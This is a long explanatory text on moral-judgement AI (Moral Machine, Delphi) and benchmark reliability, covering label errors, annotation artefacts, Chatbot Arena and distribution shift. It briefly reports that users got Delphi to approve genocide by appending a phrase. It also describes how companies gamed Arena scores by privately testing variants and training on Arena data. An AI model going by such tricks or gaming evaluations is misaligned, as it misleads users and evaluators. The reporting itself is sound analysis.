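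Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference in the probability of being spared, averaged over the dilemma's other features. The difference between young and old characters was 49 percentage points. Since one group always dies, visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with those for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Visitors had only weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Among the 492,921 people who filled in a survey about themselves, differences in age, sex, education, income, politics and religion never reversed a preference.

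Preferences differed more between countries. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which Awad and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Respondents from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

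Visitors chose to take part, and the number of respondents per country in this comparison ranged from 101 to 448,125. The clusters' match with earlier maps of cultural values is good evidence that the answers aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that the participants represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want, and they didn't think that policy must follow public opinion. A German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines prohibit distinctions based on age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

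### From answers to decisions

Three of the Moral Machine's creators also helped to design a system that would use its data to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that a machine can decide by combining people's opinions even though philosophers haven't agreed on the principles. The car would use the system only when it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do. It works in four steps:

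1. Collect comparisons. The team used 18,254,285 of them from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. Fit a model to each person. It has a weight for each of 23 features of an outcome, such as how many children survive, and adds up the weighted features to give the outcome a score.
3. Average the weights over all the people to get one summary model.
4. When a new dilemma arises, score each possible outcome with the summary model and choose the highest.

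If x and z are the feature lists of two outcomes and β is a person's list of weights, the model's probability that this person prefers x is

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β · (x − z) multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. This is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry formula.

Step 4 involves no actual vote, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the highest-scoring outcome would win, or tie for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The proof applies to the preferences in the summary model, which may differ from those of the people whose judgements it summarises.

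To measure what the averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary's choices with a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed on 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. These figures don't measure how well the individual models represent real people. In simulations with 20 features, 30 comparisons per person led to the right collective choice only 74.6% of the time, and the Moral Machine's participants made about half that many comparisons. The researchers expected much of the noise to cancel out over a million people. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but a prejudice that most participants share would remain after averaging.

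A small example shows how much can depend on who takes part. Suppose the car can spare either one child or two elderly people. A model gives points for each life spared and extra points for each child:

- People in group L care mostly about the number of lives. They give 1.0 point per life and 0.4 extra for a child, so the child scores 1.4 and the elderly pair 2.0.
- People in group C care more about children. They give 0.5 points per life and 1.5 extra for a child, so the child scores 2.0 and the elderly pair 1.0.

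| Participants from group L | Score for sparing the child | Score for sparing the elderly pair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.58 | 1.70 | Spare the pair |
| 60% | 1.64 | 1.60 | Spare the child |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.50 | Spare the child |

If the country is evenly divided but 70% of the website's visitors come from group L, the car will spare the pair, and a million more visitors in the same proportions won't change that. In the middle row, the car spares the child although 60% of participants would spare the pair, because averaging gives more influence to people with larger weights. In this kind of model, a large weight partly reflects how consistently someone answers, so people who waver have less influence.

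A team could reweight the participants to match a census, but it would still have to decide whose views should count. That decision is easier when the affected group is small. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, in which donors, recipients, volunteers and staff judged where donated food should go. Many made up to 100 comparisons each, and the resulting models correctly predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

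### Delphi

The Moral Machine covers one kind of accident, whereas Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), judges almost any everyday situation described in a line of text. It labels the situation good, bad or a matter of choice, and adds a short comment such as "it's rude". The first paper, *Delphi* (2021), gives the example that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend to spread fake news is not. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the fuller account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

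The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements, which the team assembled from four existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, and people on Mechanical Turk supplied the judgements. Where demographic information exists, most of these contributors were white Americans. People made fewer than 1.7 million decisions, because software created many of the entries. For example, one contributor wrote that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, and the software added a second statement that doing so is rude, labelled as false. The team then took an 11-billion-parameter language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions and trained it on the whole collection.

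Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's answers agreed with contributors on 92.8% of held-out cases. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, so anchoring on the answers they were shown may have raised the score. Many of the held-out cases also seem to have been easy, since training on only 0.1% of the examples gave 86.9% accuracy. GPT-4 scored 79.5%, but it was given no examples of how these contributors label situations. Such examples raised GPT-3's score from 60.2% to 82.8%.

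AI2 put Delphi online in October 2021 and reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks (AI2, 2021). Delphi's answer was that genocide was wrong, but GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* describes how users got an approving answer by adding "if it makes everybody happy". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* notes that Delphi also gave an approving answer about spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and a disapproving one only at $15 billion. Other answers were racist or sexist. Like the paid contributors to Adversarial NLI, visitors were looking for inputs that the model got wrong, though they did it for fun. Their questions differed greatly from the situations in the Norm Bank, so the 92.8% didn't measure how Delphi would perform in public. AI2 added filters, disclaimers and terms of use that visitors had to accept.

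The team also turned the public's questions into training data. It selected 78,131 of them, most about race, gender or other social identities, and had at least three contributors check Delphi's answer to each one and correct it if necessary. To measure the effect, the team used 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The original Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, and the retrained version rejected 0.7%. Some may have been rejected because they could be read as describing how the world is. When "have" was changed to "should have", the rates were 0.2% and 0.1%.

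### Objections to Delphi's premises

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a system like Delphi would be unsafe no matter how accurate it became, because its premises are mistaken. Jiang and colleagues (2025) defend most of those premises.

Delphi relies on a line of text to represent a situation. Talat and colleagues object that such descriptions are often ambiguous and leave out context that could change the verdict. Delphi's answers, however, respond to context. Its output was "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing one to save a child, and "wrong" for killing one to please a child. When Jiang and colleagues added details to simple situations, its answers always shifted in the same direction as people's. But this only shows that Delphi can use written context, and the objection is mainly about context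 the text omits.

The sample of situations must also be representative. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of the critique, questions whether anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge gaps and chose the public's questions partly to fill them. These questions fill gaps that users have already found, but they can't show how many remain.

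Another premise is that the contributors' answers are moral judgements. Delphi's output was "bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee, both for Mormons and for pregnant women. Talat and colleagues say that this mixes ethics with medical advice and religious rules. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions deliberately, citing psychological research that found no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. This is a reasonable defence of including etiquette, and perhaps religious rules, but not advice about allergies.

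The deepest disagreement is about whether Delphi merely describes opinion. Jiang and colleagues argue that it predicts what a group of people would say, and that releasing the data doesn't mean endorsing the judgements. Talat and colleagues reply that the output "it's wrong" is an instruction to the user, whatever the designers intended. Their objection to the wording is fair, since Delphi could have given descriptive answers such as "Most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong".

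If people use the output as guidance, its value depends on whether the typical judgement is good. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Talat and colleagues argue that morality isn't like this, pointing to widespread prejudice against Roma people in Europe and past support for slavery. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds have prejudices. They take their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics could start from patterns in many people's judgements, and later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those judgements.

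Delphi's developers combined the model with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult questions from the public website and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. So rules can improve answers to difficult questions while slightly reducing agreement with contributors elsewhere, but somebody has to choose the rules, and the contributors' data can't justify that choice.

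Talat and colleagues' last concern is accountability. A contributor can defend a judgement or change it after an argument, but no contributor is responsible for the new verdicts of a model trained on thousands of people's judgements. They would prefer simple safeguards, which they compare to seat belts because these protect people without understanding ethics. Jiang and colleagues answer that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, too quickly and on too large a scale for regulation and human supervision to be enough. Safeguards like seat belts work well when designers know the danger in advance. They are less suited to a chatbot that people ask whether to lie to a friend, because any reply, including a refusal, involves a judgement about what is appropriate.

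### Do people give the same answer twice?

All these systems treat a person's answer as a sign of a lasting view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled.

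In the larger of two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from it 12–14% of the time. At that rate, two answers from the same person to the same question would differ about one time in five. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

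Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers, since people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. They were less consistent when the weights fitted to all their answers gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests they found these cases close. A system that records one answer to a close case will treat it as no less firm than an answer to an easy one.

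Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person made the same choice for 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. Models trained on a perfectly consistent artificial participant matched on only 89%, so some of the disagreement came from having only 60 answers per session. Even so, one session is only a rough guide to what somebody will say the next week. Individual differences still matter, since *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individuals predicted kidney choices better than models of groups.

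### From scenarios to real choices

The choices about kidneys in these experiments were hypothetical, and people may act differently when a choice has consequences. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. In 2018, Bostyn and colleagues came closer to a real choice by telling participants that five mice were about to get an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. More people pressed the button than said they would in a written version, and participants' answers to other written dilemmas didn't predict who pressed.

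The Moral Machine's scenarios are also simpler than real accidents. They specify exactly who everyone is and who will die, whereas a real car could only estimate probabilities. Awad and colleagues expected that preferences might change once self-driving cars had killed identifiable people.

### Current language models on new and reworded cases

General-purpose language models now answer moral questions without special training like Delphi's, and their answers to Moral Machine dilemmas can come close to people's. New and reworded cases are a harder test. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several chatbots with Americans on realistic dilemmas. Unlike the people, most of the chatbots leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question to swap what "yes" and "no" meant could reverse their advice.

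Other researchers compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard vignettes but worse on new scenarios that hid the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones. Standard vignettes leave out most irrelevant details, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model would notice what matters in a user's long account of a family quarrel. Models have improved quickly since these tests, and newer ones may do better.

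### Prediction, reflection and being right

A high score on moral scenarios could support three different claims: that a model predicts what people say, that it represents what they would endorse on reflection, or that its answers are right.

Prediction is the easiest to test, using new answers from the same population. People's inconsistency limits how accurate predictions can be. On the controversial kidney pairs, a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would match only about 86–88% of their individual answers.

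*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) proposes finding out what people would endorse on reflection by presenting them with arguments and counter-arguments and recording which they accept. The resulting judgements are still their own, but they have survived challenge. Moral Machine participants, for instance, were somewhat more likely to spare executives than homeless people, and some might reject that preference if someone pointed it out. Choices between pairs can't show whether they would. Interviewers for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) also asked people directly which facts about a patient should not affect who gets a kidney. A team could then check whether a model fitted to those people's choices relies on facts they wanted to exclude.

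Even careful reflection doesn't guarantee that a judgement is right, and philosophers dispute what makes a judgement right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) questions how a benchmark built from dilemmas could show that a system's decision is moral. If the benchmark's answers come from a survey, it can only show agreement with the people surveyed. A model trained on the judgements of slaveholders could match their answers on every held-out case and still approve of slavery.

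## Testing a model with labels from the same crowd

Every test measures agreement with whoever supplied its answers, and surveys of moral opinion are an extreme case. If the same people also supplied the training labels, a model that has learned their mistakes can outscore a more accurate one, as happened with the reserve's gazelles.

### What label errors do to a score

Suppose volunteers mark whether each photograph contains an animal, and 5% of their test labels are wrong. Take a model that is right 95% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It matches their label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the photographs. Other models fare differently against the same labels:

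| Model | True accuracy | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its own, independent mistakes | 95% | 90.5% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 95% |
| Has learned the volunteers' mistakes exactly | 95% | 100% |

If the mistakes are independent and the labels' error rate e is known, the team can calculate the true accuracy as (score − e) / (1 − 2e). For the first model this gives (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 95%. For the third it gives 105.6%, which is impossible and so shows that the model and the labels share errors. A model that had learned only some of the volunteers' mistakes could produce a figure that was believable but still too high.

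### Wrong answers in standard tests

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets. They flagged items whose labels clashed with a model's predictions, then showed flagged items to five people each on Mechanical Turk. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of doodles.

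The error rate was 5.8% for the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers commonly use as a test. Deng and colleagues reported 99.7% accuracy for ImageNet in 2009, but the two checks covered different pictures and used different standards. Of the 2,916 errors, 1,428 had a clear replacement label. In another 597, both the original label and a second one fitted, and the 2009 checkers would probably have accepted those. Experts also found problems in 16% of a sample of unflagged pictures, mostly because two labels fitted.

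Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it almost reversed their order on the 1,428 pictures whose original label had a clear replacement. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that the larger models had learned the contributors' systematic mistakes. But part of the reversal comes from the comparison itself, because a model that matches the old label on one of these pictures can't also match the new one, and because the new labels began as suggestions from ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18.

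Current tests have doubtful answers too. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve language models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed 107, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Either the answer key is wrong or debatable, or the models share a mistake. No clinicians reviewed the questions, and agreement between models is weak evidence that their answer is right, as Kohli's nine-model panel showed. The 107 questions lower every score equally, so they can't affect the ranking. Neither can the 47% that every model answered correctly, so only about half the questions distinguish the models.

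Making a test harder can increase the share of its questions that have a wrong answer key. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions released in early 2025, excluded any question that a leading model of the time could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer key and that models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the key. Bad questions therefore rise from 5% of the set to about 21%, unless reviewers catch them. Any filter that keeps the questions models are marked wrong on has this effect.

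### Clues in the contributors' writing

A test can mislead even when every label is correct. An *annotation artefact* is a pattern in the data that results from how contributors work and gives away the answer. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports such patterns in two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Contributors had read a sentence and written three more: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. A model was supposed to classify each new sentence by comparing it with the original.

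Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier without giving it the original sentence. It should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time, but it scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

Contributors had taken shortcuts. To write something false, they often added "nobody" or "never", or said that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For something true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For something that might be true, they added a reason or purpose, which made those sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors".

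The researchers then divided the test items into easy ones, which the blind classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard items may be difficult for other reasons too, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on artefacts. Deleting the easy items wouldn't solve the problem, because removing every false sentence containing "no" would make the word a sign that a sentence is true or possible.

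Nie and colleagues ran the same check on their adversarial examples. In round 1, a model trained on these examples scored 71.3% with the passage and 51.0% without it. In round 2, the scores were 43.3% and 42.6%, so reading the passage barely helped. They attributed this to the difficulty of the test, since the same training data produced good results on ordinary examples.

Individual contributors also have habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few people had written most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. A model could often identify this person's questions from the text alone.

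Geva and colleagues compared a random test set with one written by five people who had contributed nothing to the training data. They repeated this with five different groups:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy with unfamiliar contributors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −12.4 to −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Some people write harder questions than others, so a drop in accuracy could reflect difficulty instead of unfamiliar habits. To check, the researchers took the most prolific contributors one at a time and moved up to 30% of each person's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10–20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that unfamiliar habits caused the drop. Accuracy hardly changed in MultiNLI, where 380 people had written about 400,000 examples.

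Geva and colleagues recommend using different contributors for training and testing. That is good advice when people write the examples, but it doesn't help with shared errors like the one about the gazelles. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards and learned the task mainly from one dataset. Today's language models probably depend less on the quirks of one group, but hiding part of each question is still an easy way to check a new test.

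### Public voting on Chatbot Arena

Another option is to let the public judge the answers instead of using an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was renamed Arena in early 2026, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which accounts for each opponent's strength.

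On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. 凤凰网 reported that the top two text models scored 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4 in the first week of September 2026. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the votes and is well within the margin of error. Arena therefore shows a range of possible ranks beside each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own.

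The score measures what voters like, which can include long answers and tidy formatting. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes and found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The highest of many scores tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. If 27 identical models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average.

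To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena was right, but a company can exploit such noise by publishing only its best result.

The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, whereas Arena calculated about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The operators' *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulated result depends entirely on how widely the researchers let the scores vary. A 50-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants, and an 11-point gain requires about 5. The smaller figure is reasonable for identical models, but real variants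 differ. Two versions of a larger model from Singh and colleagues scored 38 points apart, though again with overlapping margins.

New votes after release soon remove the effect of luck, as Arena also argued, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from suiting the voters' tastes. For example, Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the site to win votes, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

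The voters also supply training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is no evidence about human voters. That objection has some merit, but ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to do well on one crowd's prompts without improving much elsewhere.

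Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena announced $150 million of new investment in early 2026.

Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopt some of the critics' recommendations. The site labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release. It also lists the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had been retired without notice. Votes are weighted so that showing some models more often doesn't distort the scores. But companies can still test several variants privately and withdraw them, with no fixed limit on the number.

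Arena keeps finding new biases to correct. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

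Since July 2026 the site has also ranked models without new votes, using a method Arena calls AutoEval. A new model answers prompts from real users, and a reward model trained on past votes compares its answers with those of other models. This is faster, but it adds the reward model's mistakes to the voters' biases. A chatbot over-optimised against a similar reward model could also get a higher score.

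### Right once and right every time

Most scores count a question as solved if the model answers it correctly once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and required them to be right consistently. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with one question and three close variants.

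The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each of the five could solve at least one version of every question but didn't always succeed. Occasional errors add up over repeated tries, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent tries in a row right only 88.5% of the time.

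These figures don't measure how often a model will fail on everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind, which made the exam, has also started a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail.

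Rewording has a similar effect on older tests. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of each question. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the typical model answered 93.8% correctly in the original wording but only 77.8% reliably across wordings. But of the questions it failed in the original wording, the typical model answered 64% correctly in at least one other wording.

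### Correcting a count with a trusted sample

A team can measure its model's accuracy on its own material with a trusted sample, which people label without seeing the model's answers. The team can also use this sample to correct totals it calculates from the model's labels.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) provides a method for this that requires no assumptions about how the model works. Suppose the reserve's model labels 12% of a million photographs "topi", and the rangers want to know the true share.

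1. Draw 500 of the million photographs at random and have a zoologist label them.
2. Compare the two sets of labels. On 20 photographs (4% of the 500) the model has reported a topi that isn't there, and on 10 (2%) it has missed one.
3. Subtract the misses from the false alarms. On balance, the model overstates the share of topi by 4% − 2% = 2 percentage points.
4. Take this away from the model's figure for the whole collection: 12% − 2% = 10%.
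5. Calculate the margin of error. Score each sampled photograph +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0596, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.0596 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points.

The true share is therefore about 10%, give or take 2.1 points, or between 79,000 and 121,000 photographs. The model's figure of 120,000 is just inside that range. Treating it as exact would have been a mistake, because a larger collection doesn't reduce a consistent bias.

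If the rangers ignored the model and used only the zoologist's 500 labels, they would also get about 10%, but with a margin of 2.6 points. They would need about 755 labels to match the combined method's precision. The model helps because its errors vary less than the presence of topi does. With a worse model that had 10% false alarms and 8% misses, the errors would vary more than the presence of topi. The estimate would still be 10%, but the margin would grow to 3.7 points, so the rangers would do better without the model.

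*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the model gets. The estimate becomes

share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the collection − model's share in the sample)

where the first term uses the zoologist's labels. With λ = 0 the formula ignores the model, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. The data determine the best value in between. For the first model that is about 0.64, which narrows the margin to 1.9 points. For the worse model it is about 0.08, and the margin returns to 2.6 points.

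In simulations, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that Angelopoulos and colleagues' margins contain the true value as often as they should, while an earlier method's margins often don't. The margins are reliable only if the sample is drawn at random and labelled correctly. If the volunteers who missed the Grant's gazelles also label the sample, the corrected estimate for that species will still be zero. A zoologist would find about 25 in the 500 photographs, which gives an estimate of 5% with a margin of about 1.9 points. These labels would correct the total, but photographs of Grant's gazelles outside the sample would still be in the wrong folder.

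### Rare cases and future ones

A sample with no mistakes only puts an upper limit on the model's likely error rate. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. With 500 photographs and no errors, the limit is 0.6%, or up to 6,000 mistakes in the million. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 photographs without an error.

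The limit applies to the average over all photographs, and a model can be wrong about every member of a rare species without noticeably changing that average. If pangolins appear in one photograph in 10,000, the collection contains 100 pictures of them, but a random sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none. Checking extra photographs that the model has labelled "pangolin" would reveal its false alarms, but not the pangolins it has labelled "warthog". Finding those requires a much larger sample or another clue about where to look, such as a ranger's report of a burrow.

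A sample of this year's photographs also can't show how the model will handle newly arrived animals next year, like the leopards in Gorongosa. Measuring that requires a newly collected test set.

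## Accuracy in new places, with new people and at later times

A model can score lower on a new test set even when researchers try to build it the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet. They collected new pictures from about the same years on Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the first test. Contributors on Mechanical Turk checked the pictures under the original instructions, and the team selected 10,000 for the new test.

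Every model did worse, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model with 80% on the original test would therefore get about 68.6% on the new one.

Chance can't explain the fall, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is only about one point. Each point that models gained on the old test came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. This counts against the explanation that researchers had spent a decade tuning models to the old test, since the newest models should then have improved least on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, scores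 almost returned to their original level.

### How noisy answers made the new test harder

Recht and colleagues meant the new pictures to be no harder than the old ones, so they matched the two tests on *selection frequency*, the share of contributors who agreed that a picture showed the named object. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in this matching. Only about ten people had judged each picture, so some doubtful pictures got a high frequency by luck. More of these entered the new test because its pictures came from an unfiltered pool, which contains many more doubtful pictures than a finished dataset does.

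Suppose each person accepts a clear picture 90% of the time and a doubtful one 70% of the time, and the team keeps pictures that at least nine out of ten people accept. A clear picture passes 73.6% of the time and a doubtful one 14.9%. If the old dataset has 800 clear pictures and 200 doubtful ones, about 5% of those that pass are doubtful. If the new pool has 200 clear and 800 doubtful, the share is 45%. The new selection is therefore much harder than the old one, even though both met the same acceptance rule.

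Engstrom and colleagues had 40 people judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the first measurement it had been slightly higher for the new ones. After correcting for the bias in the first measurement, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. Both teams therefore attribute most of the fall to harder pictures. This weakens the more worrying explanation, that models fail on new pictures that people find just as easy.

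### New camera sites

Snapshot Serengeti, a real counterpart of the invented reserve, has run 225 automatic cameras in Tanzania. About 28,000 registered and 40,000 unregistered volunteers labelled its first 3.2 million images. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on these labels and tested them against experts' labels. The networks' averaged predictions of species were correct 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the volunteers' combined answers. If people took over the images with the lowest confidence scores, the system could match the volunteers' accuracy and still handle 99.3% of the data, most of which showed no animal.

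The team put each burst of photographs entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that near-identical frames could not appear in both. But the same cameras supplied both sets, so the 94.9% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model would work on photographs from a new location, even one nearby.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the difference with 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten of them, then tested it on other days at the same cameras and on nine cameras it had never seen:

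| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the area around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, and if coyotes often pass one particular bush, a model can learn to associate that bush with coyotes. Cropping the picture removes most of the background and halves the error, but the error at new cameras is still more than twice that at familiar ones. Light and camera angle also differ between cameras. *WILDS* (2020) turned the problem into a standard test, iWildCam, in which models train on some cameras and are scored on others.

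SpeciesNet, a free model from Google, is a recent attempt at worldwide coverage. It has 2,498 categories and was trained on more than 65 million labelled images. Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that, on camera projects held out of training, it gave a species name 83% of the time and a broader label such as "mammal" otherwise. Of the species names, 94.5% were right. People on the Wildlife Insights platform have worked with SpeciesNet's proposals since 2019, and their verified labels can become training data. If the held-out labels also came from that platform, anchoring may have raised the score.

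*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tested SpeciesNet on three collections from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The model gave the exact species for only 53% of the images, and for 34% in the Malawian woodland. When it named a species, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as in Google's test. The share of exact identifications was lower than in that test because the model named a species less often, for 57% of images instead of 83%. For another 32%, the label was correct but too broad, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Such broad labels are of no use to a ranger waiting for an alert about one species, but they misfile far fewer animals than confident guesses would.

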